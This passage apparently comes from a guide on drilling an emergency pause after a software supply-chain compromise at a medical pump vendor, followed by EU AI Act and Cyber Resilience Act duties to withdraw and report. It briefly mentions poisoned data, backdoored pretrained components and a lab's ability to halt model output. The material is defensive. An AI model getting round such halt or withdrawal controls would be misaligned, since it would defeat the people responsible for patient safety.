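2. Staff reach one another by phone, since an intruder might be reading their email and chat.
3. Somebody uses the component register to list the affected versions and hospitals. The facilitator compares the list with one prepared in advance.
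4. The team sends an urgent fix to the spare pump by the emergency route while everything else stays blocked.
5. The team returns the pump to the last sound version and confirms its hash.
6. The facilitator presents evidence that meets all the conditions for resuming except one, and asks for permission to restart. The team should refuse.

The facilitator records how long each step took and what went wrong. In a first drill, the facilitator might find that the hold took 12 minutes, that two hospitals were missing from the list, and that a nightly job on one server kept publishing throughout. A tabletop discussion would not have revealed the job, because nobody remembered the server.

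The vendor should set a time limit for each step according to how fast harm could spread. If pumps check for new software every hour, a 12-minute hold may be fast enough, but a three-hour hold is not. OpenAI reports in *Managing frontier AI risk* that it can cut off a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. This standard is demanding, though a company controls its own data centre much more directly than a vendor controls pumps in forty hospitals.

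Drills twice a year seem reasonable, with an extra one after any change to the release process. LiteLLM had relaxed its approval rule the same week that attackers used it.

### Withdrawal and reporting under EU law

The two main EU laws both require companies to act on a product that breaks the rules, but neither tells them to practise a pause. Under the AI Act, a provider that has reason to think its high-risk system doesn't comply must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, according to the European Commission's *Article 20* page. The provider must also inform its distributors and, where applicable, the companies using the system. If the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, the provider must investigate at once and notify the authorities.

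This duty starts with the other high-risk rules, in December 2027 or August 2028. It is triggered by non-compliance, and a supplier's stolen key does not by itself make a system non-compliant. But the Act requires high-risk systems to have suitable protection against poisoned data and tampered pretrained components, so a system with a known backdoor would presumably not comply. If a system only might contain a backdoor, the phrase "have reason to consider" suggests that the provider can't simply wait for proof.

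The Cyber Resilience Act (text on EUR-Lex) imposes a similar duty on manufacturers of products that contain software. From December 2027, they must correct, withdraw or recall a product if they have reason to believe that it doesn't meet the security requirements. Importers and distributors must not put such a product on the market until the manufacturer has fixed it, which is closer to a pause.

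Under the Cyber Resilience Act, authorities can also order a manufacturer to correct, withdraw or recall a non-compliant product. They can require measures even for a compliant product if it presents a significant cybersecurity risk and a risk to, for example, people's health, according to Springlex's *Article 57*. The AI Act gives authorities comparable powers, according to CMS. Those powers took effect on 2 August 2026, but enforcement depends on each member state having set up its authority, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026).

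The Cyber Resilience Act's reporting duties already apply. According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page, a manufacturer must send an early warning of an actively exploited vulnerability or a severe incident within 24 hours, and a fuller notification within 72 hours. The final report on a severe incident is due a month after the fuller notification. An incident is severe if it has led, or could lead, to malicious code in the product or in a user's systems, so a manufacturer whose signing key was stolen would probably have to report even if it paused releases in time and shipped nothing malicious. It must also tell affected users how they can protect themselves.

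A manufacturer in LiteLLM's position in October would have had to submit the early warning about a day before it knew how the attacker had got in. The manufacturer only has to state whether it suspects a malicious act and, where applicable, which EU countries it knows the product has reached, without explaining the incident. Reporting does not in itself increase the manufacturer's liability, which removes one excuse for delay.

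The AI Act allows more time. Providers of high-risk systems must report a serious incident within 15 days of learning of it, 10 days if somebody has died, and two days if it seriously disrupts critical infrastructure. Medical devices are mostly outside this scheme and entirely outside the Cyber Resilience Act, because medical device law has its own reporting rules. The pump vendor should have the right form and the right authority's phone number ready before an incident.

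According to the European Commission's *Article 73* page, a provider investigating a serious incident must not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes until it has informed the authorities. This could conflict with a fast response, because a rollback can overwrite the tampered files and destroy the evidence of what happened. The clause covers investigations, so it should not prevent a provider from rolling back to protect people. But the retailer should save a complete copy of the affected version, with its logs and hashes, before restoring the old one, and should also practise making this copy.
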